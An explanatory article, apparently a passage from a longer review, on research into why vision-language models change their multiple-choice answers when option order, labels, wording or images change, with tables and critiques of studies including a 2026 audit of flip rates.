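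### Do larger models hold steadier?

Rosenthal and colleagues repeated the test on V\*Bench with larger versions of two open models and with two small models from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 family.

| VLM | Average of 48 | Lowest | Highest | Range in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 77.44% | 72.65% | 81.71% | 9.06 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 80.52% | 78.85% | 81.54% | 2.69 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34.41% | 32.31% | 36.25% | 3.94 |
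| Gemma-3-27B | 45.09% | 41.78% | 47.65% | 5.87 |
| GPT-5.2-nano | 59.70% | 57.21% | 61.41% | 4.20 |
| GPT-5.2-mini | 70.05% | 67.61% | 71.81% | 4.20 |

The larger Qwen model's scores vary less across layouts than the smaller one's, but the larger Gemma model's scores vary more. (The paper's text gives the range of Qwen2.5-VL-7B as 7.1 points, which does not match its table.) Qwen2.5-VL-7B beats the 32-billion-parameter version in 7 of the 48 layouts. In the other two pairs, the models are about ten points apart on average, and the ranking never changes because the better model's worst layout beats the weaker model's best.

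V\*Bench has only 191 questions, which become 596 presentations when the options are rotated. GPT-5.2-mini's scores on its best and worst layouts differ by 4.2 points. That is 25 of the 596 answers, or the equivalent of about eight questions.

A range also grows with the number of layouts, since each one adds another chance of an extreme score. If 48 scores follow a normal distribution, the highest and lowest are typically about 4.5 standard deviations apart. A range of 4.2 points then implies a standard deviation of about 0.9, so an evaluator who picked a layout at random would usually get a score within about a point of GPT-5.2-mini's average. A difference of that size is much less alarming than 4.2 points, but it can still decide a ranking if the next model is one point away.

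Qwen2.5-VL-7B's scores form two groups. In the 16 layouts that separate the options with semicolons, it scores between 80.2% and 81.0% when the options are labelled with capital or lowercase letters, and between 74.2% and 76.0% when they are labelled with numbers or Roman numerals. Changing the label set changes the score by about five points, compared with less than two for changing the delimiter.

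### Sixty-one instructions

Ismithdeen and colleagues mostly changed the instruction instead, using 61 types of prompt. They tested eight open VLMs and two proprietary ones, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024 and long since superseded. The benchmarks were MMStar (1,500 questions about single images), MMMU-Pro and MVBench (4,000 questions about videos). They gave the proprietary models only 100 of the videos to save money.

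They sort the prompts into 15 categories within six groups.

| Group | What the prompts vary | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation of the choices | labels, document structure, place of the instruction | the whole question written as JSON |
| Language and style | spelling, grammar, length | an instruction full of typing errors |
| Reasoning | step-by-step thinking, hints and doubt | a claim that A has a 25% chance of being right |
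| Context and ethics | audience, role-play, bias | an order to act as a careless student |
| Task-specific instructions | what to look at, how to reply | an order to focus strictly on the image |
| Feedback and penalties | threats, rewards, competition | a $100 tip for a correct answer |

The baseline is the simplest instruction, "Answer with the option letter from the given choices directly." Ismithdeen and colleagues report deviations in accuracy of up to 15% for certain prompts and models. To find out how a model does with typical wording, they use a trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest tenth of the scores. With *N* prompts, and scores *X*₁ to *X*ₙ sorted from lowest to highest, it is

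$$\tilde{\mu} = \frac{1}{N-2k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{N-k} X_i, \qquad k = \text{round}(0.1\,N)$$

For 61 prompts, *k* is 6, so the trimmed mean averages the middle 49 scores. Dropping the six highest and six lowest scores keeps one very good or very bad prompt from dominating the result, but it also means the trimmed mean doesn't measure how badly a model does with the worst prompts.

| VLM | MMStar, baseline | MMStar, trimmed mean | MMMU-Pro, baseline | MMMU-Pro, trimmed mean |
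|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-38B | 68.5% | 67.2% | 59.3% | 57.9% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 62.5% | 61.6% | 49.5% | 47.8% |
| InternVL2.5-1B | 50.0% | 43.6% | 36.6% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o | 53.5% | 55.5% | 53.5% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51.5% | 53.3% | 58.3% | 57.0% |

For most of the open models, the trimmed mean is within two points of the baseline, but for the smallest, InternVL2.5-1B, it is 6.4 points lower on MMStar. The open models usually score slightly higher with the baseline prompt than with typical wording, while the proprietary models usually score lower with it, except for Gemini 1.5 Pro on MMMU-Pro.

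This difference affects how models compare. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-4o is 5.8 points behind InternVL2.5-38B and 4.8 points behind Gemini 1.5 Pro with the baseline prompt. By the trimmed mean, it is level with InternVL2.5-38B and slightly ahead of Gemini. An evaluator who ran only the simplest prompt would have underrated GPT-4o.

One likely reason is that the baseline includes an instruction to answer directly. Ismithdeen and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro lose accuracy when they must reply with only a letter, and gain accuracy when they can reason first. A model that writes out its reasoning does more computation before it answers, so scores from two prompts that differ in this way measure different things.

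### When a changed answer is obedience

A flip is a sign of unreliability only if the new prompt sets the same task as the old one, and many of the 61 prompts change the task. Ismithdeen and colleagues classify 26 as positive (encouraging), 18 as negative (misleading or adversarial) and only 17 as neutral. Even the neutral group includes an instruction to explain the answer to a curious ten-year-old.

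The clearest case is the careless-student prompt, which tells the model that it overlooks visual details, rushes, and makes frequent mistakes. The accuracy of the proprietary models fell by about 50% relative to the baseline, which would take a score of 54% down to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option question. A person who played the part well would get a similar result, so the drop is much better evidence that these models follow instructions than that they are unreliable.

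Several other prompts supply false or irrelevant information. One states that 70% of similar questions had C as the answer. An uncertain model that relies on this claim should choose C more often, and will lose accuracy because the claim is false. This prompt was among the worst for open models. Another prompt adds three options, "Not sure", "Evidence not sufficient to answer" and "I'll answer later". A model that picks one of these gets no credit, although an expression of doubt might be what a user wants. By contrast, the hint that A has a 25% chance of being right carries no information when there are four options, so a model that shifts toward A because of it is making a mistake.

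In their main comparison, Ismithdeen and colleagues conclude that proprietary models are more sensitive to wording than open ones. They calculated the standard deviation of the scores within each category of prompts and set a threshold of 0.78 points. The proprietary models exceeded it in all 15 categories, while at least five of the eight open models exceeded it in only six. But 0.78 is the median of all the standard deviations, so about half of them must lie above it however steady the models are. It is also small, though larger than the variation of less than 0.3 points that they measured when they ran the open models three times with the same prompts.

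The proprietary models seem more sensitive to a prompt's meaning than to its presentation. The paper reports that typing errors, prompt length and formats such as JSON hurt the open models but not the proprietary ones. The proprietary models are affected by the role they are given, how they may reply, and whether they may reason. Ismithdeen and colleagues give a similar explanation, that these models follow instructions more closely. So although the study calls the proprietary models more sensitive, they are the better choice for a user worried about stray punctuation.

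The researchers also gave the open and proprietary models different answer instructions, based on what had worked for each group. One step-by-step prompt asks the model to think and then reply only with a letter. Another asks for the letter in the last line, which leaves room for visible reasoning. The proprietary models appear to have received the second version. If so, it is hardly surprising that step-by-step reasoning helped the proprietary models but not the open ones, because the open models had no room to write any reasoning down.

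The two studies seem to disagree about brackets. Ismithdeen and colleagues recommend labels of the form (A) for open models because these scored slightly better than the baseline, while Rosenthal and colleagues found double brackets the most harmful delimiter. Both tested LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL. Rosenthal and colleagues' stricter grading probably explains much of the difference. Ismithdeen and colleagues also used only capitals, and most of the harm Rosenthal and colleagues found came from lowercase letters.

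### Rephrased questions and altered pictures

Real users also phrase the same question differently and take pictures in different light. In *PARC*, Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues (2025) varied both the text and the image in 11 ways. They tested 22 open VLMs, all much older than today's, on MMBench and six datasets in which the model compares two images and answers "Left" or "Right".

Six of the variations are reformulations, which should not change the answer. The other five are semantic changes, such as inserting "not", which change the correct answer. The language model LLaMA3-70B rewrote the questions.

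The number of correct options changes too. In a three-option question with one right answer, negation usually produces two right answers, so guessing succeeds 67% of the time instead of 33%. To make scores comparable, Schmalfuss and colleagues calibrate each score *s* against the score *s*_rand that guessing would give:

$$s_{\text{calib}} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{s - s_{\text{rand}}}{1 - s_{\text{rand}}} & \text{if } s \ge s_{\text{rand}} \\[2ex] \dfrac{s - s_{\text{rand}}}{s_{\text{rand}}} & \text{if } s < s_{\text{rand}} \end{cases}$$

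A calibrated score is 1 for a perfect result, 0 for guessing and −1 for the worst possible result. In the three-option example, an accuracy of 70% becomes 0.55 for the original question but only 0.10 for its negation. Before calibration, the models seemed to do better on MMBench's negated questions than on the originals, but after it they did worse. They also did worse on the negated questions in a two-option dataset, where negation doesn't change the odds of guessing correctly.

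The next table gives calibrated averages over the 22 models. Consistency is the share of questions on which a model's two answers match after a reformulation or differ after a semantic change.

| Variation | Should the answer change? | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: "Which animal has longer fur?" | | 0.49 | |
| Instruction: "State which animal has longer fur." | no | 0.46 | 0.78 |
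| Shorter: "Which fur is longer?" | no | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Longer: "In the presented picture, ..." | no | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Image blurred | no | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| Image brightened | no | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Image rotated by 90° | no | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| "Not" added | yes | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| "More" replaced by "less" | yes | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| "Longer" replaced by "shorter" | yes | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Left and right images swapped | yes | 0.53 | 0.46 |
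| Correct image replaced by a wrong one | yes | 0.33 | 0.00 |

Making the question wordier lowers calibrated accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42. On a two-option dataset, where guessing gives 50%, that would be a fall in raw accuracy from 74.5% to 71%. But on NYU-Depth V2, a two-option dataset, the calibrated consistency for wordier questions is 0.49, so the two answers differ about 25% of the time (the flip rate over two presentations). Accuracy falls much less than this because, as with reordered options, answers that go from right to wrong are largely offset by answers that go from wrong to right.

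Schmalfuss and colleagues conclude that VLMs are most sensitive to semantic changes, but "sensitive" is confusing here because the models usually fail by keeping the same answer when they should change it. For example, a model that always answers "Left" is perfectly consistent under every reformulation but fails every semantic change. The low scores in the lower half of the table therefore point to poor understanding of words like "not" or a fixed preference for one side, rather than instability under rewording.

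The swapped images illustrate the second possibility. A calibrated consistency of 0.46 on two-option questions means that the models switched their answer to the other side 73% of the time when the images were swapped. In the other 27% of cases they named the same side both times, so at least one of the two answers was wrong. Average accuracy rose slightly after the swap, so an evaluator looking only at accuracy would not have noticed the inconsistency.

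Changes to the image are harder to interpret than changes to the wording, because they can remove visual evidence that rewording leaves intact. If brightening a photograph washes out the detail needed to answer the question, a wrong answer reflects that loss.

### A single score for reliability

Schmalfuss and colleagues also propose a reliability score that combines accuracy with the model's certainty. To measure certainty, they use conformal prediction, a method that turns a model's probabilities into a set of likely answers. They tune the set so that it contains the right answer at least 90% of the time. If *P* is the number of options and *C* the number that stay in the set, then

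$$\text{cert} = 1 - \frac{C-1}{P-1}, \qquad \text{rel} = (2\,\text{acc} - 1)\times\text{cert}$$

With four options and two left in the set, certainty is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. On two-option questions, an accuracy of 80% and a certainty of 0.5 give a reliability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. A confident model scores 1 if it is always right and −1 if it is always wrong, while a completely uncertain model scores 0.

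If reliability is 0.3, certainty and calibrated accuracy are both at least 0.3. For two-option questions, this follows because reliability is certainty multiplied by calibrated accuracy (2acc − 1), and the product of two numbers between 0 and 1 cannot be larger than either.

For other datasets, they replace acc in the formula with acc raised to the power *m*, where *m* = log 2 / log(1/acc_rand), so that guessing still gives a reliability of 0. Reliability can then exceed calibrated accuracy, so it is no longer a strict lower limit. On MMBench, where guessing gives 27%, *m* is about 0.53. A fully certain model with 50% accuracy gets a reliability of 0.39, modestly above its calibrated accuracy of 0.32.

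A model can score high and still be sensitive to the prompt. For example, a model whose reliability drops from 0.6 to 0.4 when the wording changes has a higher average than one that stays at 0.3. The separate consistency score measures stability better, although the two scores were closely correlated across the 22 models.

### Why some families do better

InternVL2-40B was the best of the 22 models on both measures, with an average reliability of 0.40 and a consistency of 0.71. The worst was a version of CogVLM trained to locate objects in images, at −0.12 and 0.02. Its negative reliability means it did worse than guessing.

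Larger models did better within most families. In the InternVL2 family, consistency rose from 0.31 with 1 billion parameters to 0.71 with 40 billion. Size was a poor predictor across families, since InternVL2-2B came close to LLaVA-1.5-13B on both measures. Image resolution is an unlikely cause of the gaps between families, because they were just as wide when only the text changed. Schmalfuss and colleagues considered it because InternVL2 accepts larger images than most of the other models.

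One suspected reason some models are more reliable than others is their training data. The Cambrian models, trained on about 10 million carefully selected examples, were more reliable than comparable models trained on more than a billion examples collected mostly from the web. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from a handful of model families that also differ in architecture and training method, and some of their developers have not published how much data they used. Training the same model on different data would test the explanation far better than comparing finished models.

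## Why does a change that leaves the question the same alter the answer?

A VLM picks the option with the highest score, and both the picture and the prompt's layout can add to that score. Suppose the picture gives the correct option 2.0 and its closest rival 1.6, and whichever option comes first gets an extra 0.5. If the correct option comes first, it wins 2.5 to 1.6. If the rival comes first, the correct option loses 2.0 to 2.1, even though the picture adds the same amount to each option's score as before.

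Language models turn such scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing it by the total of the exponentiated scores. With only these two options, the probability of the correct one falls from 71% to 48%. The drop is fairly modest, but the answer changes because the software reports only the most probable option.

The same bonus affects other questions differently.

| Question | Correct option's score | Rival's score | Correct option first | Rival first |
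|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 3.0 | 1.0 | right | right |
| Close, evidence favors the correct option | 2.0 | 1.6 | right | wrong |
| Close, evidence favors the rival | 1.6 | 2.0 | right | wrong |
| Clear but mistaken | 1.0 | 3.0 | wrong | wrong |

The answer flips only if the gap between the two scores is smaller than the bonus, so answers with close scores flip most often. The bonus also corrects some answers the model would otherwise get wrong, which helps keep average accuracy steady.

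A lower flip rate does not necessarily mean a smaller bias. If a model's gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 2.5, a bonus of 0.5 flips its answers to 20% of the questions. The same bonus would flip only 10% for a better model with gaps spread evenly between 0 and 5.

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, use nearly the same model for text-only systems. They assume that the probability of choosing a label is a product:

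$$P(\text{label } i) = \frac{1}{Z}\; P_{\text{prior}}(\text{label } i)\; P_{\text{content}}(\text{option beside label } i)$$

The first factor is the model's bias toward the label regardless of the option's content, the second is the probability it assigns to that content, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so a bonus of 0.5 means the model favors one label over the others by a factor of *e*^0.5, or about 1.65.

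The formula assumes that the bonus is the same for every arrangement of the options. This is probably too simple, because Zong and colleagues tried a fixed correction for preferred labels on text-only models and it hardly improved worst-case accuracy.

### When the label has no token of its own

A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. It may cut "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so "A" never appears as a separate token in the list of options, even though the model has to answer "A".

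Rosenthal and colleagues compared accuracy in layouts with and without a separate token for each label. They also measured the cosine similarity between the embedding of a fused token such as "(A" and that of the bare label. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

| VLM | Similarity of fused and bare labels | Change in accuracy without a separate label token |
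|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 0.01 | −5.0 points |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.03 | −43.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.24 | +0.9 points |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.26 | −18.3 points |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.27 | −30.6 points |
| Phi-4 | 0.61 | +4.2 points |

The seventh model, Gemma-3, has a tokenizer that kept the label separate in every layout, and its accuracy varied least.

Rosenthal and colleagues suggest that a fused token cannot replace the label if its embedding is too different from the label's. Phi-4 fits this explanation because it has the highest similarity and loses no points. Qwen2.5-VL does not fit, because it also loses no points despite having slightly lower similarity than Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-OneVision. Phi-3.5 has the lowest similarity but loses only five points.

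Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-OneVision use the same type of tokenizer, so fusion alone cannot explain why two of them lose accuracy and the third does not. The models must have learned to handle the fused tokens differently. Even within one model, fusion is not always harmful. The tokenizer splits both "(A)" and "(a)" into two tokens, neither of which is the letter alone, but LLaVA-OneVision handles "(A)" well and its accuracy collapses only with "(a)".

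Most of that collapse came from replies that the grader rejected. The experiment capped each reply at the length of the longest label, which was one token for LLaVA-OneVision. If the model copied "(a" from the prompt, it would reach the limit and score zero, even if it had picked the right option. This is a guess, but it would explain why so few replies were valid. If it is right, tokenization mainly causes unreadable answers and is much less responsible for flips.

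Rosenthal and colleagues changed the layout and kept the questions the same, so their comparison shows that the layout causes the loss. It does not separate the effect of tokenization from that of punctuation, because "(A)" and "A." differ in both. A cleaner test would give the model the same text, "(A)", split into two tokens in one run and three in another.

Splitting a label into more tokens seems to matter less. When the label and its punctuation took up more than two tokens, accuracy changed only slightly, and the direction varied by model.

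### Attention heads that copy a label

A language model contains many attention heads. Before the model writes a token, each head computes weights that determine how much information it takes from each earlier token. Some heads specialize in finding an earlier token and copying it, which is all that a multiple-choice reply requires.

Rosenthal and colleagues looked for copying heads in Qwen2.5-VL. For every head, they measured the attention from the answer position to each option label, then calculated the margin between the highest and second-highest values. A wide margin means the head concentrates on one label. They found four heads that were among the top ten for every ordinary label set on V\*Bench, and compared the total margin of these four with the model's accuracy.

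| Labels | Margin, A-OKVQA | Accuracy, A-OKVQA | Margin, V\*Bench | Accuracy, V\*Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 0.609 | 87.5% | 0.651 | 80.1% |
| A, B, C, D | 0.596 | 87.6% | 0.648 | 79.6% |
| alpha, beta, gamma, delta | not tested | not tested | 0.620 | 76.7% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.526 | 85.7% | 0.543 | 75.5% |
| I, II, III, IV | 0.509 | 86.2% | 0.499 | 74.3% |

The correlation between margin and accuracy is 0.93 on both benchmarks. This would fit the numerical example if labels that are harder to copy shrink the gap between the scores. With a gap of 0.2 instead of 0.4, a smaller bonus is enough to change the answer.

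But a correlation over four or five label sets is weak evidence. With four, unrelated numbers would correlate this strongly in one direction or the other about 7% of the time, and with five about 2%. The pattern also comes down largely to ordinary letters doing better than numbers and Roman numerals, which differ from letters in many other ways. (Rosenthal and colleagues measured attention in a single layout but averaged accuracy over 12. That mismatch does not create the pattern, since the accuracies for the matching layout on A-OKVQA give a correlation of 0.97.)

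The direction of cause is also unclear, because concentration on one label may result from the model already having high confidence in its answer. Switching off the four heads and measuring accuracy again would be a much better test of whether they affect the model's answer.

### Does the bonus belong to the place or to the letter?

In an ordinary list, A is always first and D is always last, so a preference for the first place can't be distinguished from a preference for the letter A. Zheng and colleagues tested 20 text-only language models to try to separate position bias from what they call token bias, a preference for the label itself.

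One experiment shuffled the labels, so that a list might run B, D, A, C from top to bottom. A model that prefers the first position should then spread its extra picks over all four letters, while a model that prefers the letter A should still favor A wherever it appears. Another experiment removed the labels and had the model choose an option by its text.

The researchers measured bias by calculating accuracy separately for the questions whose correct answer was A, B, C or D, then taking the standard deviation of the four figures. A model with no preference for any letter should score close to 0. The table gives the results for GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU and on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

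| Prompt | Bias, MMLU | Accuracy, MMLU | Bias, ARC | Accuracy, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 5.5 | 67.2% | 3.3 | 84.3% |
| Shuffled labels | 5.1 | 63.9% | 3.7 | 80.3% |
| No labels | 1.0 | 66.7% | 0.6 | 84.9% |

Shuffling the labels left GPT-3.5-turbo's bias almost unchanged, but removing them eliminated most of it, so the model seems to favor particular letters. Zheng and colleagues conclude that token bias is a primary cause of these preferences, and that position bias is present but irregular.

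The results for other models were more mixed. Three of the open models, including Llama-30B, still had a pronounced bias without labels. For two Llama 2 models, removing the labels slightly increased the bias on MMLU and ARC, perhaps because the two kinds of bias had been canceling out. For the open models, the two conditions also differ in more than the labels, because without labels the researchers determined the answer by comparing the probabilities of whole option texts, adjusted for length.

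*When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) challenges part of this account. It describes a test in which researchers shuffled the options together with their labels, but the change in bias varied too much between models to support a conclusion. They then replaced the letters with rare symbols that have no natural order. The models still favored some symbols over others, so label preferences are not limited to familiar letters. Shuffling the symbols changed the bias unpredictably, and this test did not cleanly separate label preferences from position preferences either.

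There is some evidence of token bias in VLMs too, though most models and layouts that Rosenthal and colleagues tested showed no strong preference. The Roman numerals that LLaVA-OneVision favored were in the same positions as the letters they replaced, so a fixed preference for a position cannot explain why it favored them.

Training data doesn't seem to fully explain why models prefer some answer letters, though some letters may be correct more often than others in the examples a model learns from. Zheng and colleagues found no consistent preference among models of different sizes trained on the same data. Llama-30B even avoided C when the prompt contained only the question but favored C when the prompt also included five solved examples.

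### Labels and the content beside them

A model might also associate certain labels with certain kinds of answer. Zong and colleagues looked for this in Llama2-13B, a text-only model, on ARC-Challenge. They ran all 24 orders of the options with capital letters, lowercase letters and Roman numerals as labels, and checked whether reordering affected the model in the same way with each type of label.

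The correlation was 0.76 between capitals and lowercase letters, but only 0.36 between capitals and Roman numerals. Accuracy in the original order was similar for all three, at 55.1%, 54.9% and 52.5%. So a model can score nearly the same with two sets of labels and still fail on different questions or in different orders.

Zong and colleagues suggest that the model has learned shortcuts linking labels to answer content. This remains conjecture, because simple token bias, a preference for certain labels regardless of content, could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model favors A among capital letters and III among Roman numerals. With capitals, it would go wrong when a plausible wrong answer comes first, and with Roman numerals, when that answer comes third. The orders that cause errors would differ between the two label sets, even though the model had not linked any label to particular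 content.

Rosenthal and colleagues have more direct evidence that a label's meaning can interfere. They tested Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-VL on V\*Bench with unusual labels, each a single token for both models, and averaged accuracy over 12 layouts.

| Labels | Phi-4 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 72.6% | 80.1% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 71.6% | 75.5% |
| alpha, beta, gamma, delta | 70.9% | 76.7% |
| I, II, III, IV | 62.0% | 74.3% |
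| north, east, south, west | 49.2% | 65.3% |
| key, desk, tree, sea | 45.0% | 60.8% |

The Greek names do nearly as well as ordinary letters, although models have probably seen few multiple-choice questions with such labels. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that familiarity cannot be the whole explanation, which seems reasonable, though they did not count how often each label appears in the training data. (They also write that Greek names beat numbers in both models, but in Phi-4 the numbers are slightly ahead.)

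Models do much worse when the labels have meanings of their own. A word such as "desk" could distract a model that is answering a question about furniture. Some of the drop may also come from a confusing instruction. The researchers' standard instruction is to reply with "only the letter", which describes "alpha" much better than "desk".

### Reading in one direction

The language model in a typical VLM processes tokens in one direction, so the vector it computes for a token can use only that token and the ones before it. If 4 is the first option in the apple question, the model computes the vector for "4" without information about the other options. If 4 comes last, the vector can reflect all three of them. Reordering the options therefore changes their vectors as well as their positions, even when only the wrong options move.

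This follows from the model's design, but it doesn't determine how much the answers will change. A model could learn to compensate, and on clear questions a small change in the vectors should make no difference.

Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, measured a large effect of one-directional reading in 21 text-only models. They moved a reading passage without changing the order of the options. Average accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came before the question and options, but 54.5% when it came after them, which was almost the same as the score with no passage.

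They then altered the models' internal computations to test the explanation. With the passage first, they blocked attention from the option tokens to the passage, and accuracy fell to 42.5%. With the passage last, they replaced the options' vectors in the middle and later layers with those from the passage-first layout, and accuracy rose from 54.5% to 60.5%.

These interventions are strong evidence that accuracy depends on whether the option vectors contain information from the passage, but they do not account for the whole effect. Replacing the vectors recovered about 40% of the gap between the layouts. Blocking attention lowered accuracy more than moving the passage did, so it may have disrupted something else as well.

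Ok and Lee also tested whether forgetting the options or unfamiliarity with the worse layout explained the gap in accuracy. The models could repeat the options about as accurately in the worse layout as in the better one, or more accurately, so they had not forgotten them. Five solved examples in the worse layout raised accuracy by only about three points, which suggests that unfamiliarity was not the main problem. Models that read in both directions had almost no gap between the layouts (0.02 points), but they differ from the others in more than their reading direction.

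*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) reports a related experiment on the VLM Qwen3-VL-8B, using 250 pairs of yes/no questions with the question placed either before or after the image. Accuracy was almost the same, at 57.6% with the question first and 58.8% with it last.

The researchers then blocked the attention that runs directly from the answer position to the question. This lowered accuracy by 5.6 points when the question came last, but did not lower it when the question came first. With the question first, the model relied directly on the image tokens, and blocking attention to them lowered accuracy by 9.6 points. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen text tokens had no clear effect. So changing the order changed which part of the prompt the model relied on directly to answer, even though average accuracy hardly changed. A likely reason is that image tokens placed after the question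 can already contain information about the question.

Both experiments show that one-directional reading can make order matter. But they moved whole blocks of the prompt, so it is still an inference that one-directional reading also explains why answers change when the options are reshuffled.

### Asking another model for the reason

Paruchuri and colleagues looked for causes in the answers by having a judge model, Gemini-Pro, assign examples of flips to one of six types of failure. In a sample of 126 flips from three benchmarks, on visual mathematics, medicine and general knowledge, the judge labeled 58% as "content rationalization", meaning that the tested model appeared to be justifying the content of the answer it had chosen.

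The judge gave the same label to 80% of a sample of 49 flips that followed a reordering of images. Paruchuri and colleagues treat this figure as exploratory because they drew the sample before removing questions that refer to an image by its position.

The labels are not very reliable. When three judge models from different companies sorted 225 flips into three broader classes, their agreement had a kappa of 0.30. Kappa is 0 when judges agree as often as expected by chance, and 1 when they always agree. If the three classes were equally common, a kappa of 0.30 would mean two judges agreed on about 53% of the flips, compared with 33% by chance. Paruchuri and colleagues call the labels "diagnostic, not causal".

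A model could also rationalize its answer under any of the proposed causes. In the numerical example, a model that picks the rival because of the 0.5 bonus can still write a plausible argument for the rival's content. A judge reading that argument could not detect the bonus.

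## Do 2026 models still change their answers when the order changes?

Models in 2026 still change their answers when the order changes, although the best do so on a minority of questions. In May 2026, Paruchuri and colleagues tested 18 VLMs in an audit called Facet-Probe, and none gave the same answers in every order. The steadiest, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed its answer on 13.4% of questions over six orderings. Some of those changes would have happened without reordering, because models can give different answers to the same input. The audit carefully measures how often that happens for only two models, both from Google.

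### Five things to reorder

Six of the 18 models are proprietary ones from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and the other 12 are open models from the Qwen3.5-VL, InternVL3.5, Kimi-VL and MedGemma families. Paruchuri and colleagues took between 70 and 200 questions from each of 12 datasets and reordered five kinds of material: the answer options, short passages of evidence, ranked search results, sets of images, and mixed sequences of text and images. They drew six orderings for each question and gave the same six to every model.

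For a model *m* and a type of reordering *f*, with *N* questions and *K* orderings, the flip rate is

$$\text{FlipRate}_{m,f} = \frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{i=1}^{N_f} \mathbf{1}\Big[\,\big|\{y_{i,m,f,1},\ldots,y_{i,m,f,K}\}\big| > 1\,\Big]$$

Here *y* is the content of the model's answer to question *i* in a given ordering. The curly brackets contain the distinct answers, and the bold 1 adds one to the count if there is more than one.

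The table gives flip rates over six orderings for four of the models and the average for all 18.

| Reordered material | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT 5.5 | Qwen3.5-VL-27B | Average of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer options | 11% | 13% | 9% | 27% | 36% |
| Evidence passages | 13% | 24% | 23% | 34% | 41% |
| Ranked documents | 8% | 11% | 26% | 29% | 26% |
| Images | 10% | 13% | 15% | 26% | 24% |
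| Mixed text and images | 25% | 26% | 24% | 38% | 50% |
| **Mean of the five** | **13%** | **17%** | **19%** | **31%** | **35%** |

The least stable model, Qwen3.5-VL-0.8B, flipped on 62% of questions on average, and on 79% when the options moved.

Comparing only two of the six orderings will show fewer changes than these figures suggest. If a flipped question gets just two different answers across the six orderings, split anywhere from five to one to three to three, then two orderings picked at random will produce different answers 33% to 60% of the time. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, a flip rate of 13.4% would then mean different answers on about 4% to 8% of all questions.

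### How many flips happen without reordering?

The share of questions on which a model changes its answer when the images are reordered can't, by itself, show whether the order caused the changes. Suppose that share is 10%. The order may have had no effect if the model also changes its answer on 10% of questions when an evaluator sends the original input six times, but it explains all the changes if the model's answers to the repeated input never vary.

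The same input can produce different answers even at temperature 0, the setting that turns off random sampling. A provider's servers may compute slightly different probabilities from one call to the next, which can change the answer when two options are almost equally likely. In a model that reasons at length before answering, one different word early on can lead to a different conclusion.

Paruchuri and colleagues therefore sent the original ordering six times and subtracted the resulting flip rate, the noise floor:

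$$\Delta_{\text{order}} = \text{FlipRate}_{\text{reordered}} - \text{FlipRate}_{\text{same input}}$$

They ran this control on the two Gemini models at temperature 0. MedFrameQA contains medical questions about several images, and the version of MedXpertQA used here pairs medical questions with passages of evidence.

| Dataset and reordered material | Model | Reordered | Same input | Difference |
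|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedFrameQA, images | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% | 3% | 7 points |
| MedFrameQA, images | Gemini 3 Flash | 14% | 10% | 4 points |
| MedXpertQA, evidence passages | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 11% | 9 points |
| MedXpertQA, evidence passages | Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 15% | 6 points |

On MedFrameQA, order seems to account for most of Pro's flips but less than a third of Flash's. Pro flipped on about 20 of the 195 questions, against a noise floor of about 6, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. Flash's difference could easily be chance, with about 27 flips against a noise floor of about 20. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, 51% to 75% of the two models' flips exceeded the noise floor when the options moved.

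The subtraction gives only an estimate, as Paruchuri and colleagues acknowledge. It assumes that the model is about as erratic in the original order as in the others, and the result can be negative.

An appendix lists overall noise floors of 12.7% for Pro and 18.7% for Flash, close to their average flip rates under reordering of 13.4% and 18%. This similarity doesn't show that order has no effect, because the appendix doesn't specify which questions the floors cover. Pro's floors in the verified tests are all below 12.7%, so the overall figure probably includes questions that Pro answers less consistently. Subtracting it from 13.4% would then compare two different sets of questions.

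The other four proprietary models are reasoning models from Anthropic and OpenAI that don't accept a temperature setting, so their answers may vary more from call to call. When the researchers sent the same input three times, Claude Opus 4.7 gave inconsistent answers in 6.3% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 27.0%, ChatGPT 5.5 in 28.7% and ChatGPT 5.4-mini in 31.0%. Again, they don't say which questions they used, so these figures can't be subtracted from the flip rates above. Still, the differences are large enough that a comparison of Claude with ChatGPT may partly reflect random variation.

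Paruchuri and colleagues provide better evidence that order matters for these models too. They took a majority vote over three calls for each ordering, which should remove much of the random variation. The flip rate stayed within four points of its single-call value for all six proprietary models. If noise had caused most of the flips, voting should have lowered the rate more.

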